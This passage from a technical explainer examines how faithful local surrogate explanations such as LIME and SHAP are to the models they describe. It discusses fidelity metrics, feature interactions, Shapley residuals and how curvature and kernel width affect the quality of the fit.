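Here w is the list of weights in g. (Read literally, the formula printed in the paper divides by each weight separately, which overshoots the threshold whenever g has more than one feature.)

In one example, a model gives a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. Changing the three features that SHAP ranks highest, including a cut in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, lowers the score to about 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. The calculation assumes that she can change each feature by any amount without affecting the others. It also depends on units, since measuring income in pounds or in thousands of pounds changes which application counts as closest.

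Advice with a high prescriptivity can still fail. If the applicant follows g's advice to the 0.80 threshold and f returns 0.76, the prescriptivity is 0.95 but the bank still refuses her. If f returns 0.84, the prescriptivity is again 0.95 and she gets the loan. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) points out that LEAF penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, and proposes a version that compares f's and g's full lists of class probabilities.

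Prescriptivity measures something that ordinary fidelity misses. For one prediction about caffeine use, with explanations limited to four features, LIME's agreement with f over its own neighbourhood was 0.762 and SHAP's was 0.375, yet SHAP had the higher prescriptivity. Across 100 people in the same dataset, Amparore and colleagues found that both methods gave usable prescriptions for linear and logistic models, and that SHAP did moderately well for random forests. Neither method did well for neural networks, support vector machines or nearest-neighbour models, however many features they allowed.

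LEAF also measures how much the selected features overlap when a method explains the same input repeatedly. SHAP was perfectly stable on the caffeine data, which have ten features, but it became unstable on larger datasets, where the software samples groups of features instead of trying every group.

### Tests on transparent models

One way to check a score is to give it an explanation known to be right. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A tree reaches each prediction by testing a few pixels in turn, so they took those pixels as the true explanation and weighted them by impurity, a measure of how well each test separated the training examples. They applied four scores to 2,000 validation images, first with black backgrounds and then with textured ones.

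| Score | Value they treat as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

They concluded that current fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the explanation they treated as true correctly identifies the pixels the tree tested but doesn't necessarily give them the right weights. The weights are based on impurity, which doesn't measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed, so even an ideal metric could give this explanation a less than perfect score. Region Perturbation measures the average fall in output, and its best possible value depends on the model and need not be 1.

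The comparison between backgrounds is more convincing. A black patch is hard to notice on a black background but stands out clearly on a textured one, and both correlation scores were much lower on the textured background. This supports the worry that the scores partly measure how f reacts to strange inputs.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that Tomsett and colleagues had already found in 2020 that both Region Perturbation and faithfulness estimate were unreliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from the same work that no single metric should be treated as authoritative, and it recommends reporting several metrics along with their disagreements. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still selects faithfulness estimate as well suited to tabular classification.

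Shanklin and colleagues interpret the disagreements more charitably. In their account, every score depends on which inputs the tester compares, what counts as agreement and how the results are combined. The general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so the tester has to justify them by the purpose of the explanation. This account fits the film review well, where "what would be enough for a high score?" and "what would lower the score?" have different answers, but it wouldn't justify a score that rates a scrambled explanation above an intact one.

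### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested for this failure in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* and proposed their own score. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from it.

One study compared LIME and SHAP with two methods that draw one curve per feature for the whole dataset. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets a feature to the same value in every row, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the average changes in the model's output over narrow intervals of the feature, which avoids most of the unrealistic combinations of feature values that PDP creates.

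LIME was run on 300 training rows. Its weights are slopes, so each was converted into a contribution by multiplying it by the difference between the row's feature value and the average. SHAP values are already contributions and needed no conversion. For each feature, the contributions were sorted into 20 bins by feature value, and the bin averages were joined into a curve. The prediction for a new case is the sum of the curves' values at that case's feature values, plus a constant. Only the constant is fitted to f's outputs, so a flexible model can't make up for a poor explanation. The score is the R² of these predictions against f's outputs on held-out data.

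A theorem supplies the benchmark. If the features are independent, the best additive approximation to f, in mean squared error, is

f_add(x) = E[f(X)] + Σ cⱼ(xⱼ)

where cⱼ is the PDP curve for feature j, shifted to average zero. With independent features, setting everyone's income to £30,000 gives the same average as looking only at people who earn £30,000. Each curve therefore captures everything that one feature can predict by itself. What remains of f averages zero at every value of every single feature, so no other set of one-feature curves could capture any of it. Rescaling the curves can't help either. When features are correlated, both results can fail.

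Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four model families: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The averages on the real datasets were:

| Method | R² against f, no fitting | R² after rescaling each curve |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

LIME was significantly worse than each of the others without fitting. SHAP's lead depended on correlations between features. SHAP was slightly worse than PDP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average, as the theorem predicts. It beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets.

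Rescaling removes most of LIME's deficit, so much of the problem is the size of its contributions. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to shrinkage from LIME's ridge regression. Converting slopes into contributions may also be part of the problem. For example, if f(x) = x² and x is normally distributed around zero, the exact slope at every point is 2x. Multiplying that slope by x gives a contribution of 2x², which is twice the right size, and the reconstructed predictor has an R² of 0.

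LIME still does poorly after rescaling. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer put f's own predictions through the same binning with no explanation involved, and this scored 0.781, higher than LIME's 0.762. The other methods beat the control, though ALE's lead could be chance. These results apply to LIME with binning switched off and the other settings at their defaults, so it drew its copies around the training-data average. They don't show how well a tightly local surrogate would do near its own input, and a score built from one curve per feature couldn't measure that anyway.

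### The corruption test

Selbæk and Hammer compared their score with five established ones by deliberately damaging explanations. In one version, they added random noise to the curves, at 0.5, 1 or 2 times each curve's spread. In another, they shuffled each curve's values, so the effect of a low income might be assigned to a high one. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each score rated the intact explanation above the damaged one, where 0.5 is chance.

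| Score | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Reconstruction R² | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Infidelity handled noise but usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects, and infidelity mostly tests size. A mismatch of units may also contribute. They used small random perturbations, for which infidelity requires slopes, but the curves contain contributions, and Yeh and colleagues say that these two kinds of attribution should be compared separately. The result is a good reason not to apply infidelity to an explainer's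 output without checking which kind of attribution it contains, but it is weaker evidence against using infidelity to test LIME's slopes.

Sparseness and complexity measure how concentrated the attributions are on a few features. Noise tends to inflate some feature's attribution at random, which makes the attributions more concentrated and improves both scores. Neither score measures faithfulness, but benchmark suites often report them alongside scores that do, so a reader could easily mistake an improvement in either one for a better explanation.

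A score can pass this test and still be a poor measure of quality. Max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation when the input moves slightly, did well because noise and shuffling make the curves jagged. But an explanation that never changes has a perfect max-sensitivity, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge, so a list of zeros would score better than every real explanation. Faithfulness correlation had the best average, but it would miss the shrunken weights that made LIME do so badly in the reconstruction. Selbæk and Hammer also concede that damaging curves may favour scores computed from curves, including their own.

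### Close to the model, far from the data

A surrogate can also match a model closely and still miss the reason for using that model. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Each surrogate is global, meaning that one linear function is fitted to the network's outputs across the whole dataset, rather than a separate one around each input. Eshbaugh's linearity score, λ(f), is the R² between the network and its surrogate.

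On medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, so the surrogate missed 8% of the variance in the network's predictions. The network predicted actual costs with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression on the data and only 0.67 for the surrogate. The missed 8% was large enough to contain nearly all of the network's advantage over linear regression, which was 9% of the variance in costs.

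The surrogate did worse than the ordinary regression, which is more surprising. If all these figures described the same population, adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems unlikely for medical costs. Some of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the models or split the data.

Eshbaugh also ran the comparison on California house prices, with training restricted to the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's RMSE on actual prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in that range, but 0.086 lower in the richest 10%. The network was much less accurate in the richest 10% than in the middle range, yet λ was about 0.65 in both.

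The same arithmetic applies to local surrogates, although Eshbaugh did not test them. An explanation with a local R² of 0.92 does not account for 8% of f's variation near the applicant, and that 8% may include the behaviour that led the bank to choose a complex model over a linear one.

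## Feature interactions

A linear surrogate g adds up separate feature contributions, so it cannot reproduce the interactions between features in f. The size of the resulting error depends on both f and the neighbourhood. When the features vary independently, a standard statistical decomposition gives its exact size.

### The additive share of a model

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes f as a constant plus one term for every group of features:

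f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the average of f, each fᵢ is the main effect of one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is the interaction of a pair. The sum continues up to a single term for all the features together. For a model with ten features, it has 1,024 terms, including 10 main effects and 45 pair interactions. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) credits Hoeffding (1948) with the decomposition and Sobol' (1993) with the indices that express each term as a share of f's variance.

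The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* points out that, without further rules, one could give the main effects arbitrary values and let the last term absorb whatever remained. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule, which defines a group's term by averaging f over every feature outside the group, then subtracting the terms for all smaller groups inside it. With two features, f₁ is the average of f at a given x₁, minus f₀, and f₁₂ is what remains of f after subtracting f₀, f₁ and f₂.

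A formula can look like a pure interaction and still have main effects. If f(x) = x₁ · x₂ and both features are always positive, raising x₁ raises f whatever the value of x₂, and the decomposition counts that general tendency as a main effect of x₁.

When the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. For two features, Borgonovo et al. (2021) write this as

Var(f) = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂

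The additive share, (V₁ + V₂) / Var(f), is the highest R² that any sum of one-feature functions can reach over that neighbourhood. The R² of g therefore cannot exceed it, however g is fitted. A linear g may fall short of it, because main effects can be curved. With on/off features, each main effect takes only two values, and a straight line can pass through both, so everything the best linear surrogate misses is interaction.

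The ceiling applies to LIME's default treatment of tabular data. LIME samples each feature's bin independently and multiplies the sample's weight by the same factor for each feature that changes bin, so the features remain independent after weighting. Binning adds a further loss because f can vary within a bin but g can't. For text, LIME first picks how many words to delete, so the word indicators are correlated and the formula is only approximate.

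Correlated features make interactions harder to define. Fumagalli and colleagues compare two ways of averaging over the features outside a group. If the tester averages over those features' overall distribution, a linear model has no interactions, but f has to score combinations that may never occur. If the tester averages only over values that occur alongside the group's values, even a linear model has an interaction term that comes from the data. In 2007, Hooker proposed a generalised decomposition that requires each term to be uncorrelated only with the terms for its own subsets, and *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) extends it. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) still describe estimating such a decomposition from data as challenging. A tester who judges g on real applicants can fit the best additive model directly and use its R² as the ceiling,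 but can't calculate that ceiling by adding up separate variances.

### Requiring both conditions or either one

Suppose a lender considers only whether an applicant earns over £25,000 (z₁ = 1) and whether she has a clean payment record (z₂ = 1). The output of f is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. A strict lender requires both conditions (logical AND), and a lenient lender requires at least one (logical OR).

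Fit g to all four combinations with equal weight. The weight on each condition is then the average of f when the condition holds, minus the average when it doesn't. For the strict lender this is 1/2 − 0, and for the lenient lender it is 1 − 1/2, so all the weights are 1/2:

strict: g = −1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2

lenient: g = 1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2

| Good income, clean record | Strict f | Strict g | Lenient f | Lenient g |
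|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Yes, no | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| No, yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| No, no | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Every gap between f and g is 1/4 in size, so the squared gaps add up to 1/4. The squared deviations of f from its average add up to 3/4 for both lenders, so R² is 2/3. In the functional ANOVA, V₁, V₂ and V₁₂ are all 1/16.

The two lenders have the same weights and the same R², but they respond differently to a single change. If an applicant who meets both conditions misses a payment, the strict lender refuses her and the lenient one still lends. If an applicant who meets neither condition gets a pay rise, the strict lender still refuses her, but the lenient one now lends. Each change moves f by either 0 or 1. The weight of 1/2 is the average of these two values, and no single applicant's outcome changes by that amount.

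The film-review classifier used earlier to illustrate infidelity treated "excellent" and "superb" just as the lenient lender treats its two conditions.

The constants in the two surrogates differ, but that doesn't help much in practice to tell the models apart. Suppose one model scores applicants 0.3, or 0.7 if they meet both conditions, and another scores them 0.1, or 0.5 if they meet at least one. Both have the same surrogate, 0.2 + 0.2z₁ + 0.2z₂. For an applicant who meets both conditions, g is 0.6, while the models return 0.7 and 0.5. Here f(x) is above g(x) when the applicant needs both conditions and below it when either is enough, so the gap between them does carry some information. With more features, this gap is the sum of all the interactions at x, which can cancel out.

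A linear surrogate can also fail to capture any of the variation in f. For example, a fraud check might flag an application when exactly one of two features is present, a ticked "joint application" box or a second signature. This is an exclusive or (XOR). Ticking the box triggers the flag if there is no second signature and removes it if there is one, so its average effect over the four combinations is zero. The same is true of the signature. The surrogate is therefore the constant 1/2, with both weights zero and an R² of 0. Someone who saw only the weights would wrongly conclude that the check ignores the only two features it uses.

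*LIMEtree* (2020) warns that interactions can also distort LIME's explanations of images, where the on/off features are segments of the picture. It tests this by blanking out every segment except the one with the highest weight and checking the model's output.

### How the weighting changes the weights

Suppose the conditions hold independently, each with probability p after weighting. Both weights are then p in the strict lender's surrogate and 1 − p in the lenient lender's. Equal weighting is the special case p = 1/2. As the kernel narrows around an applicant who meets both conditions, p approaches 1, so the strict lender's weights approach 1 and the lenient lender's approach 0. These limits match what happens when one condition fails, since the strict lender's decision changes and the lenient lender's does not.

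*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) argues, with supporting experiments but no proof, that LIME in general tends towards these leave-one-out effects as the kernel narrows. At the other extreme, when all combinations have equal weight, LIME's weights are Banzhaf values, which are each feature's effect averaged equally over every combination of the other features.

LIME's defaults for tables are close to neither case, and here they give a more misleading result. Suppose the strict lender requires an income in the top quarter and debts in the bottom quarter, and the applicant meets both conditions. A randomly drawn copy has a 1/4 chance of sharing her bin on any given feature. With ten features and the default kernel width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, weighting raises this only to about 0.26. Each condition would get a weight of about 0.26 for the strict lender,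 who would refuse her if she failed either one, and about 0.74 for the lenient lender, who would still approve her if she failed only one. A reader who used the weights to judge how precarious her loan was would wrongly conclude that it was more precarious with the lenient lender.

The default weights are accurate only for the whole range of applicants. Across that range, moving into the top income quarter gets more people a loan from the lenient lender than from the strict one, because few of the copies meet the debt condition.

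### Products of continuous features

Interactions are much less damaging when features are continuous, because continuous features can change by small amounts. For example, the yearly interest on a loan is the amount borrowed times the rate, so interest on £10,000 at 5% is £500. A surrogate fitted close to that point gives a weight of £0.05 per extra pound borrowed and £100 per extra percentage point. Each weight is exactly right if only that feature changes. If the loan grows by £2,000 and the rate by one point, g predicts an increase of £200, but the true increase is £220. If both changes are half as large, g predicts £100 and the true increase is £105, so the error falls from £20 to £5.

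In general, let f(x) = x₁ · x₂, and let the samples around x be x₁ + s·u₁ and x₂ + s·u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal variables. Multiplying out gives

f = x₁x₂ + x₂ · su₁ + x₁ · su₂ + s² · u₁u₂

A linear g can reproduce everything except the last term. The weight on the first feature is x₂ and the weight on the second is x₁, so each weight is the other feature's value at x. The linear terms have a variance of s²(x₁² + x₂²), and the last term has a variance of s⁴, so

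RMSE = s²

R² = (x₁² + x₂²) / (x₁² + x₂² + s²)

At x = (1, 1), R² is 0.995 for s = 0.1, 0.89 for s = 0.5 and 0.33 for s = 2. The x² example gave the same values at x₀ = 1, so a tester can't determine from R² alone whether g is missing an interaction or curvature. Changing one feature at a time distinguishes the two. The product is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so g fails only when both change, whereas for x² it fails as soon as the single feature changes.

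The weights can mislead even when the fit is very good. At x = (0, 3), the first feature has a weight of 3 and the second has a weight of 0. The second feature determines how much the first one matters, but its zero weight makes it look irrelevant.

On/off features have no equivalent of a small s. The interaction between two of them is f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which is 1 for the strict lender and −1 for the lenient one at any kernel width. Narrowing the kernel only moves the error to combinations with less weight in the fit. For an applicant who meets neither condition, the strict lender's surrogate, with leave-one-out weights of 1 and 1, returns −1, while the lenient lender's, with weights of 0 and 0, predicts a loan. Adding a product term, z₁z₂, to g would fit both lenders exactly. A linear surrogate also fits worse when more features act jointly. For a lender that requires three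 conditions, its R² is only 3/7 when all combinations are weighted equally.

### Searching for local interactions

*iBreakDown* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) looks for interactions around a single prediction. It builds on Break Down, an older method that fixes features one at a time at their values in the case being explained. Each feature's contribution is the resulting change in f's average output over the dataset. In an additive model, the contributions don't depend on the order in which features are fixed, so contributions that change with the order are a sign of interactions.

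They show this with a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. The table gives the contributions for one passenger.

| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down, one order | Break Down, another order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Ticket class | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.66 | 0.48 |

Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the disagreement between all the columns to interactions. The two Break Down columns support this, because they differ only in order, yet the contribution of ticket class changes sign. The disagreement between LIME and SHAP is weaker evidence. LIME compares bins and SHAP compares the prediction with an average, so their numbers could differ even for an additive model.

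The iBreakDown algorithm adds a search over pairs. It first calculates Δᵢ, the change in the average output when feature i alone is fixed, and Δᵢⱼ, the change when i and j are both fixed. The interaction is the difference

Δᴵᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ − Δᵢ − Δⱼ

The program then sorts all the single-feature contributions and interactions by size and works down the list, accepting an entry only if none of its features has already appeared. After that, it fixes the accepted features and pairs in that order and reports how far each one moves the average prediction. For a pair, it reports one number that combines the main effects with the interaction.

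Under this rule, a pair appears only if its interaction is larger than either member's separate contribution. If 40% of the strict lender's applicants meet each condition independently, the average output is 0.16. For an applicant who meets both conditions, fixing one raises the average to 0.40, so each Δᵢ is 0.24. Fixing both raises it to 1, so Δᵢⱼ is 0.84 and the interaction is 0.36, which puts the pair first. If 60% of applicants meet each condition, each Δᵢ is still 0.24 but the interaction is only 0.16. The algorithm then lists the conditions separately and reports no interaction, even though the lender's rule is the same.

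Gosiewska and Biecek ran the method on 28 binary classification datasets. On each, they trained a random forest and three gradient boosting models, which add up many small decision trees, with a maximum tree depth of 1, 2 or 3. They explained 50 predictions from every model, for a total of 5,600 explanations. According to the counts in their tables, 2,036 of these (36%) contain interactions, although they conclude that the majority do. The share is 33% for boosting at depth 2, 46% at depth 3, 51% for random forests, and 44% overall if the depth-1 models are excluded.

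These counts still show that flexible models often make predictions in which some pair of features matters more jointly than separately. On monks-problems-2, a logic puzzle dataset, interactions appeared in more explanations as model depth increased, as one would hope. The algorithm found none at depth 1, some in 18 of the 50 explanations at depth 2, and at least one in every explanation at depth 3. Accuracy on this dataset also improved when the models could use interactions.

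The depth-1 models are a useful control because each of their trees tests a single feature, so Gosiewska and Biecek treat the models as additive. The algorithm still found interactions in 205 of the 1,400 explanations (15%), spread over 8 datasets. They attribute this to correlations in the data. But the algorithm as printed sets a feature to the same value in every row and then averages, so the interaction for a truly additive f is exactly zero, however correlated the features are.

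There are at least two other possible causes. Boosted classifiers usually add up their trees on a log-odds scale, so a depth-1 model is no longer additive once its output is converted to a probability. The algorithm also has no minimum size for an interaction, so a rounding error could put two features that the model ignores on the list as a pair. On one dataset it reported four or more interactions in all 50 explanations of the depth-1 model but none at depth 2, where real interactions were possible. Correlations can't easily account for this, because both models used the same data. The benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence that interactions are common, but it gives little information about how much of f they account for.

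### Shapley residuals

A Shapley value also averages over interactions, and *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) measures what the averaging discards. One example is a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. For a light reading of 320 at 10 a.m., fixing the light level first raises the average predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40, while fixing it after the hour lowers the prediction from 0.25 to 0.01. The light level contributes +0.16 in one order and −0.24 in the other. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.04, which a reader would probably take to mean that light hardly matters.

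With two features, the Shapley residual's length is half the difference between the two contributions, here 0.20. For more features, Kumar and colleagues place each subset of features on a corner of a cube with one dimension per feature, and record how the average prediction changes along each edge when a feature joins the subset. For each feature i, they then assign numbers to the corners so that the differences along the edges are as close as possible to the recorded changes where i joins, and to zero where other features join. The full set's number minus the empty set's number is feature i's Shapley value, and the mismatch that remains along the edges is its residual. All the residuals are zero exactly when every feature adds the same amount regardless of which others are already present.

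The residuals can distinguish models that have identical Shapley values. If the features are independent with mean zero, both x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ have Shapley values of 1 for every feature at (1, 1, 1). Raising x₂ by 1 from that point adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's. The residuals are all zero for the first model but nonzero for x₂ and x₃ in the second. The residual for x₂ and x₃ together is zero, so they interact only with each other. A linear surrogate fitted close to (1, 1, 1) would also distinguish the models, because its weights for the second would be 1, 2 and 2.

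Kumar and colleagues' admissions example is harder for both kinds of explanation. A university scores applicants by g + d − 2gd and admits those with a score above zero. Gender, g, is 1 for women and −1 for men, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. A woman applying to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department scores 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero, her Shapley values for gender and department are both 0. A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations does worse, because it gives gender a weight of +1, as if being a woman had helped her, with an R² of 1/3. A reader who saw the surrogate's nonzero residuals would at least have reason not to take the zero Shapley values at face value.

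Correlated data cause a similar problem for residuals as for the functional ANOVA. One version of SHAP fills in missing features with values that tend to accompany the known ones. Kumar and colleagues find that for the linear model x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), with a correlation of α between the features, this version gives both features a residual of 2α, although the model contains no interaction. The version that fills in missing features without regard to the known ones gives residuals of zero, so it is the better choice for studying f itself.

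The calculation needs f's average output for every subset of features, which limits it to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether people make better decisions when they see residuals. They warn that practitioners may misinterpret residuals, as they already misinterpret Shapley values.

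## Curvature and the size of the neighbourhood

A product of two features causes the same kind of error in a linear surrogate as a curve in one feature, because in both cases the slope of f changes with the input. For a smooth f, one formula covers both cases.

### How much a line loses

Take a quadratic f with gradient b at x, which is the list of its slopes, one per feature. Its second-derivative matrix, H, records how those slopes change. Each diagonal entry of H is the curvature along one feature, and each of the other entries is the interaction of a pair. Suppose the tester has put the features on a common scale and draws samples x + s·u, where u is a list of independent standard normal variables. Then

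f(x + su) = f(x) + s·(b·u) + (s²/2)·uᵀHu

A linear g can reproduce the middle term, which has a variance of s²|b|². The last term keeps its value when u changes sign, so it has no correlation with any feature, and g can match only its average. The variance of uᵀHu is 2|H|², where |H| is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). This leaves an error with a variance of s⁴|H|²/2, so

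RMSE = s²|H| / √2

R² = |b|² / (|b|² + s²|H|²/2)

The earlier results for x² and x₁ · x₂ are special cases. For other smooth functions, the formula is an approximation that improves as s shrinks.

R² stays above 0.9 when s is below about 0.47·|b|/|H|. The size of the usable neighbourhood therefore depends on the ratio of slope to curvature, and a steep model can be easier to explain than a flat one. In a related point about smoothness, Plumb and colleagues note that a linear model with large coefficients changes quickly, but a linear explanation fits it perfectly.

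Interactions lower R² more as the number of features grows. Suppose every slope is 1, every feature has a curvature of 0.2, and s = 1. Without interactions, R² is 0.98 for any number of features. If every pair also has an interaction of 0.2, R² is 0.83 with ten features and 0.33 with a hundred, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features.

### The fitted slope is an average slope

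In one dimension, the least-squares slope is cov(a, f(a)) / s², where a is a random sample. The normal density φ satisfies (a − x)·φ(a) = −s²·φ′(a), so integrating by parts turns the covariance into s² times the average of f′. This is Stein's lemma, and with several features it gives

w = E over a ∼ N(x, s²I) of [ ∇f(a) ]

The weights of g are therefore f's slopes averaged over the neighbourhood. For a quadratic f, the changes in slope on opposite sides of x cancel, so the average equals the slope at x. For other functions the two can differ: when f(x) = x³, the slope at x = 0 is 0, but the fitted slope is 3s².

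Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used this result to connect two kinds of explanation that researchers had mostly studied separately. SmoothGrad averages the gradient of f over noisy copies of the input, so it needs access to gradients. C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features, fits a line to f's outputs on noisy copies. Agarwal and colleagues proved that both methods converge to the same weights if they draw the noisy copies from the same normal distribution. In tests on small neural networks and three datasets, about 100 samples were enough to bring the two explanations close together.

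C-LIME leaves out LIME's bins, kernel weights and sparsity limit, and it centres its samples on x. The result therefore doesn't apply to LIME's default output for tabular data, which compares ranges of values.

Averaging over a wider region also makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues bound how quickly the weights can change as x moves, and the bound is proportional to the largest gradient divided by s. Two applicants with nearly identical applications are guaranteed similar explanations only if s is large compared with the difference between them. (The constant in the printed bound, ½, appears to be too small. For f(x) = |x| near zero, the weight changes at a rate of about 0.8/s.)

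### The effect of the probability scale

Some curvature comes only from the scale of the output. A logistic regression adds up weighted features to get a log-odds score z, then converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If feature j has weight wⱼ in z, the slope of p along that feature is

p(1 − p) · wⱼ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.21 at the loan applicant's 0.71 and 0.0099 at 0.99. A narrow surrogate fitted to probabilities would therefore give income a weight about 25 times smaller for an applicant at 0.99 than for one at 0.5, although the model treats their incomes identically. The weight is small because a small change in income would barely move the first applicant's probability, not because the model hardly uses income.

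A feature with a small weight can also have a large effect. If a feature contributes 6 to the log-odds of an applicant whose predicted probability is 0.99, removing it would lower that probability to about 0.20, a fall of 0.79. A line with the same slope as the model at 0.99 would predict a fall of only 0.06.

Converting z to a probability also makes f curved. If τ is the standard deviation of z over the neighbourhood, the curvature formula gives R² ≈ 1 / (1 + τ²(1 − 2p)²/2). With τ = 0.5, R² is close to 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.89 at p = 0.99. The matrix H also has non-zero off-diagonal entries, so the probabilities contain interactions even though z is a plain sum.

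A tester can avoid all this by fitting g to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of p, which requires only f's outputs. If f is a logistic regression, the surrogate then recovers it exactly. Plumb and colleagues did something similar for a network that predicts deaths in hospital, explaining its scores before they were converted to probabilities. But log-odds magnify differences near 0 and 1. A move from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as a move from 0.50 to 0.91, and an output of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds.

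### Why narrowing LIME's kernel can fail

If f is smooth and its slope at x isn't zero, R² tends to 1 as s shrinks, so in principle a small enough neighbourhood removes the problem of curvature. LIME often can't benefit from this because it draws its copies before applying the kernel.

This caused the all-zero explanation described earlier, in which almost all the sample weight fell on x. Gaudel and colleagues obtained it for a random forest trained on wine data, with a kernel width of 0.1 and binning switched off. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features. For the two wines whose scores they plot, the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of f's variance at any width.

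Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, identify a second cause. LIME fits its weights by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, with λ = 1 by default. With one feature, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares slope by V/(V + λ), where V is the weighted sum of the feature's squared deviations. A narrow kernel makes V tiny. If V is 0.01, the reported weight is about 1% of the least-squares slope. Visani and colleagues argue that the penalty is not useful here, since f's outputs contain no noise.

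LIME can give random copies of an image extremely small weights. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) uses a kernel width of 0.25, which it gives as LIME's default for images, and measures distance by the number of missing super-pixels. A copy with one super-pixel missing then has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. With 20 super-pixels, only about 2 in 100,000 random copies have at most one missing, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. In one of the paper's examples, two explanations of the same image from different random seeds had a Jaccard index (their overlap, from 0 to 1) below 0.4, even with 16,384 copies.

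Tan and colleagues' remedy is to build the kernel into the sampling, so that the program draws nearby copies more often and weights all copies equally. This gives the same surrogate in the limit but needs far fewer copies. However, on/off features remain discrete, and at a width of 0.25 only about two draws in a million would differ from the original image at all. Tan and colleagues therefore also allow other distributions, such as normal noise around x.

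### Continuous sampling

Gaudel and colleagues propose S-LIME, which replaces on/off changes with small continuous ones. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise with spread σ to the original values. For an image, it fades each super-pixel towards black by a random fraction of up to σ. All samples have equal weight, so a small σ no longer leaves the regression with a single useful point. As σ tends to zero, the regression coefficients tend to the gradient of f, provided f is differentiable and the explanation has no sparsity limit.

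The table gives average R² for some of their tests, with σ chosen separately for each method to maximise its average score.

| Data | Model | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar10 photographs | AlexNet | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| MNIST digits | VGG16 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| FordA time series | ResNet | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Diabetes records | Small neural network | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Compas criminal records | Logistic regression | 0.42 | 1.00 |
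| Compas criminal records | Random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

S-LIME usually does much better than LIME on smooth models, but it has little advantage on random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Part of the gain may come from an easier test, since each method seems to be scored on its own neighbourhood, and s-LIME's can be much smaller. Comparing the explanations with the features a model actually uses avoids this problem. On the Compas logistic regression, LIME recovered 52% of those features on average, and s-LIME recovered all of them.

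Continuous sampling also changes what the explanation measures. Fading a patch of sky by 1% tests how f responds to slightly darker sky, which may reveal little about how f would respond if the sky were missing. Text does not allow such small steps, and Gaudel and colleagues say that s-LIME cannot be defined for it.

### A good fit at the wrong scale

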